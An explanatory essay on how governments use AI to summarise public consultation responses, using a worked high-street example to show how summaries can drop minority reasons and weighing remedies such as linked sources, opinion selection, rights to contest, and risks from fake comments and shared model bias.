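Governments more often use models to analyse what real people have submitted. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, by the OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examines 50 cases from 22 countries. Tools that sort and summarise comments were among the most common, along with chatbots and translation. Its chapter *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* classes 32 of the 50 as pilots or one-off projects.

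The chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* explains the appeal of using AI to analyse consultation responses. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and analysing one with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months. A government team built a program called Consult to find the themes in responses, and tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. It identified themes well and sped up the analysts' work, but had trouble detecting when a theme was missing. In Cambridge, council staff estimated that a similar tool halved the time they needed to analyse comments on neighbourhood design.

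If the UK used Consult for every consultation, it might save 75,000 hours and £20 million a year. That is 125 hours per consultation. It is also £267 for each hour saved, so the estimate must include more than analysts' ordinary pay.

The study's cases came from desk research, and the OECD cautions that they may not be typical. In the OECD's surveys, fewer than one in three people expect their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a consultation. The OECD concludes that AI can't fix the lack of a link between consultations and decisions, which was also vTaiwan's main weakness.

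### How a reason disappears

Faster summaries also make it easier to lose information without noticing. Beth Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that every summary determines what an institution learns and what disappears. Suppose a council asks whether to close the high street to cars and receives 100 comments.

| Comments | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | For | The air would be cleaner and walking would be safer |
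| 30 | Against | Shops would lose customers |
| 8 | For, with an exception | They can't walk far and need to park near the pharmacy |

A model might write: "Most residents support the closure because they want cleaner air and safer walking. Some are concerned about access and the effect on local shops." Both sentences are true and sound fair, but an official could easily take "access" to mean delivery vans. The council could have met the eight residents' need by keeping a few disabled parking spaces, but it would have no reason to do so from this summary.

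Giving each view space in proportion to how many people hold it would not help much, since eight people out of 100 would get eight words of a 100-word summary. A count of supporters and opponents would not show their view at all, because they would be counted among the supporters of the closure.

Real summaries have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and found that summaries by 18 language models tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that a summary can also depend on the order in which the model receives the comments. The Habermas Machine represented minority views better, but its groups had about five members, each of whom could object to the draft.

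### Testing the remedies

One proposed remedy is to link each part of a summary to the comments behind it. In France, a tool called Panoramic.AI lets people ask questions about a citizens' convention on the end of life and refers them to videos and written records. In the high street example, an official who clicked on "access" would find the eight comments. But if the model had left "access" out of the summary, the official would have no link to those comments.

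Links from comments to the summary would catch more omissions. The program could show where each comment is reflected in the summary and list those left out. Staff could read that list if there were 100 comments, but it might be too long if there were 30,000.

Another remedy is to make dissent visible by publishing a selection of real comments instead of a single summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing them. One standard, called justified representation, requires that if k comments are chosen for n people, no group of at least n/k people who support the same comment is left entirely unrepresented. With seven comments for 100 residents, the guarantee covers only groups of 15 or more, so the eight who need parking could be left out. Extending the guarantee to them would take 13 comments. A selection is good at showing the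 views of sizeable minorities in their own words, but it can miss a reason that few people share.

The third remedy is a right to contest the summary, which seems to work best when contesting is part of the process. The Habermas Machine asked everyone for a critique, and minority views gained weight. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that analyses recorded group conversations while participants are still in the room, so that they can correct the analysis.

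A right to object is much weaker if people have to remember to use it. In Habermolt, 9% of users ever revised an opinion. If each of the eight residents were equally likely to object, the chance that at least one would do so would be only about 52%. Someone would also have to answer the objection. A council could email each resident the sentence meant to represent their comment and ask whether it does. Checking one sentence takes much less effort than checking a whole report.

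### Fake participants and model bias

None of these remedies helps if the comments are fake. The OECD warns that people could use AI to flood consultations with misleading contributions. Someone who sent the council 200 invented comments against the closure would raise the opposition from 30% to 77%. Officials who followed the links would find 200 plausible comments, each perhaps worded differently enough to get past a search for duplicates.

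Checking identities or choosing participants at random would help, but both cost money and may put people off. A site with AI delegates has the same problem, since one person could run many of them. Consultation Guru points out that even an excellent analysis can't make an unrepresentative group representative.

Bias in the models is harder to detect because it can affect honest contributions. The OECD notes that models work less well in languages with little training text, so a summary may misrepresent people who write in them. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that bias in their machine's statements caused the changes of opinion in the citizens' assembly, but they studied one model in one country and could have missed a small bias.

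Shared bias is a particular danger with AI delegates. If a thousand delegates run on the same model and have little information about their users, their votes may mostly reflect the model's biases but look like broad agreement among a thousand people.

### Whether people still learn from one another

Supporters of deliberation usually hope people will learn from hearing one another's reasons. Members of a Habermas Machine group never talked to one another and read only the machine's statements. They said their view moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and didn't change in 60%. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's findings as statistically sound, but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Agreeing on a statement doesn't guarantee stronger relationships, because someone can accept a compromise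 without knowing why anyone else wanted it.

The people who read one another's opinions directly did not move closer to agreement. This is weak evidence that people learn more from a mediator than from conversation, because these participants could not reply to one another. Agreement is also a poor measure of learning, since people can understand an opposing reason for the first time and still reject it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives people less chance to form relationships than a meeting would.

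Users with delegates don't even see the group statement unless they go and read it. Low and colleagues consider it an open question whether Habermolt can change its users' minds. The exchange may have little effect on the delegates either. Jang and colleagues showed simulated citizens an argument against their position and varied who had supposedly made it. In all six models, fewer changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. When the program presented the argument as their own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% changed sides. Habermolt's delegates draw on real users' memories, so they might behave differently.

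Researchers could test learning more directly by asking each participant, a week after a deliberation, to write down the best reason for the other side's position. They could then ask people on that side whether they recognise that reason as their own. Comparing the results for people who talked to one another, people who used a mediator and people who sent a delegate would show how much each group learned.
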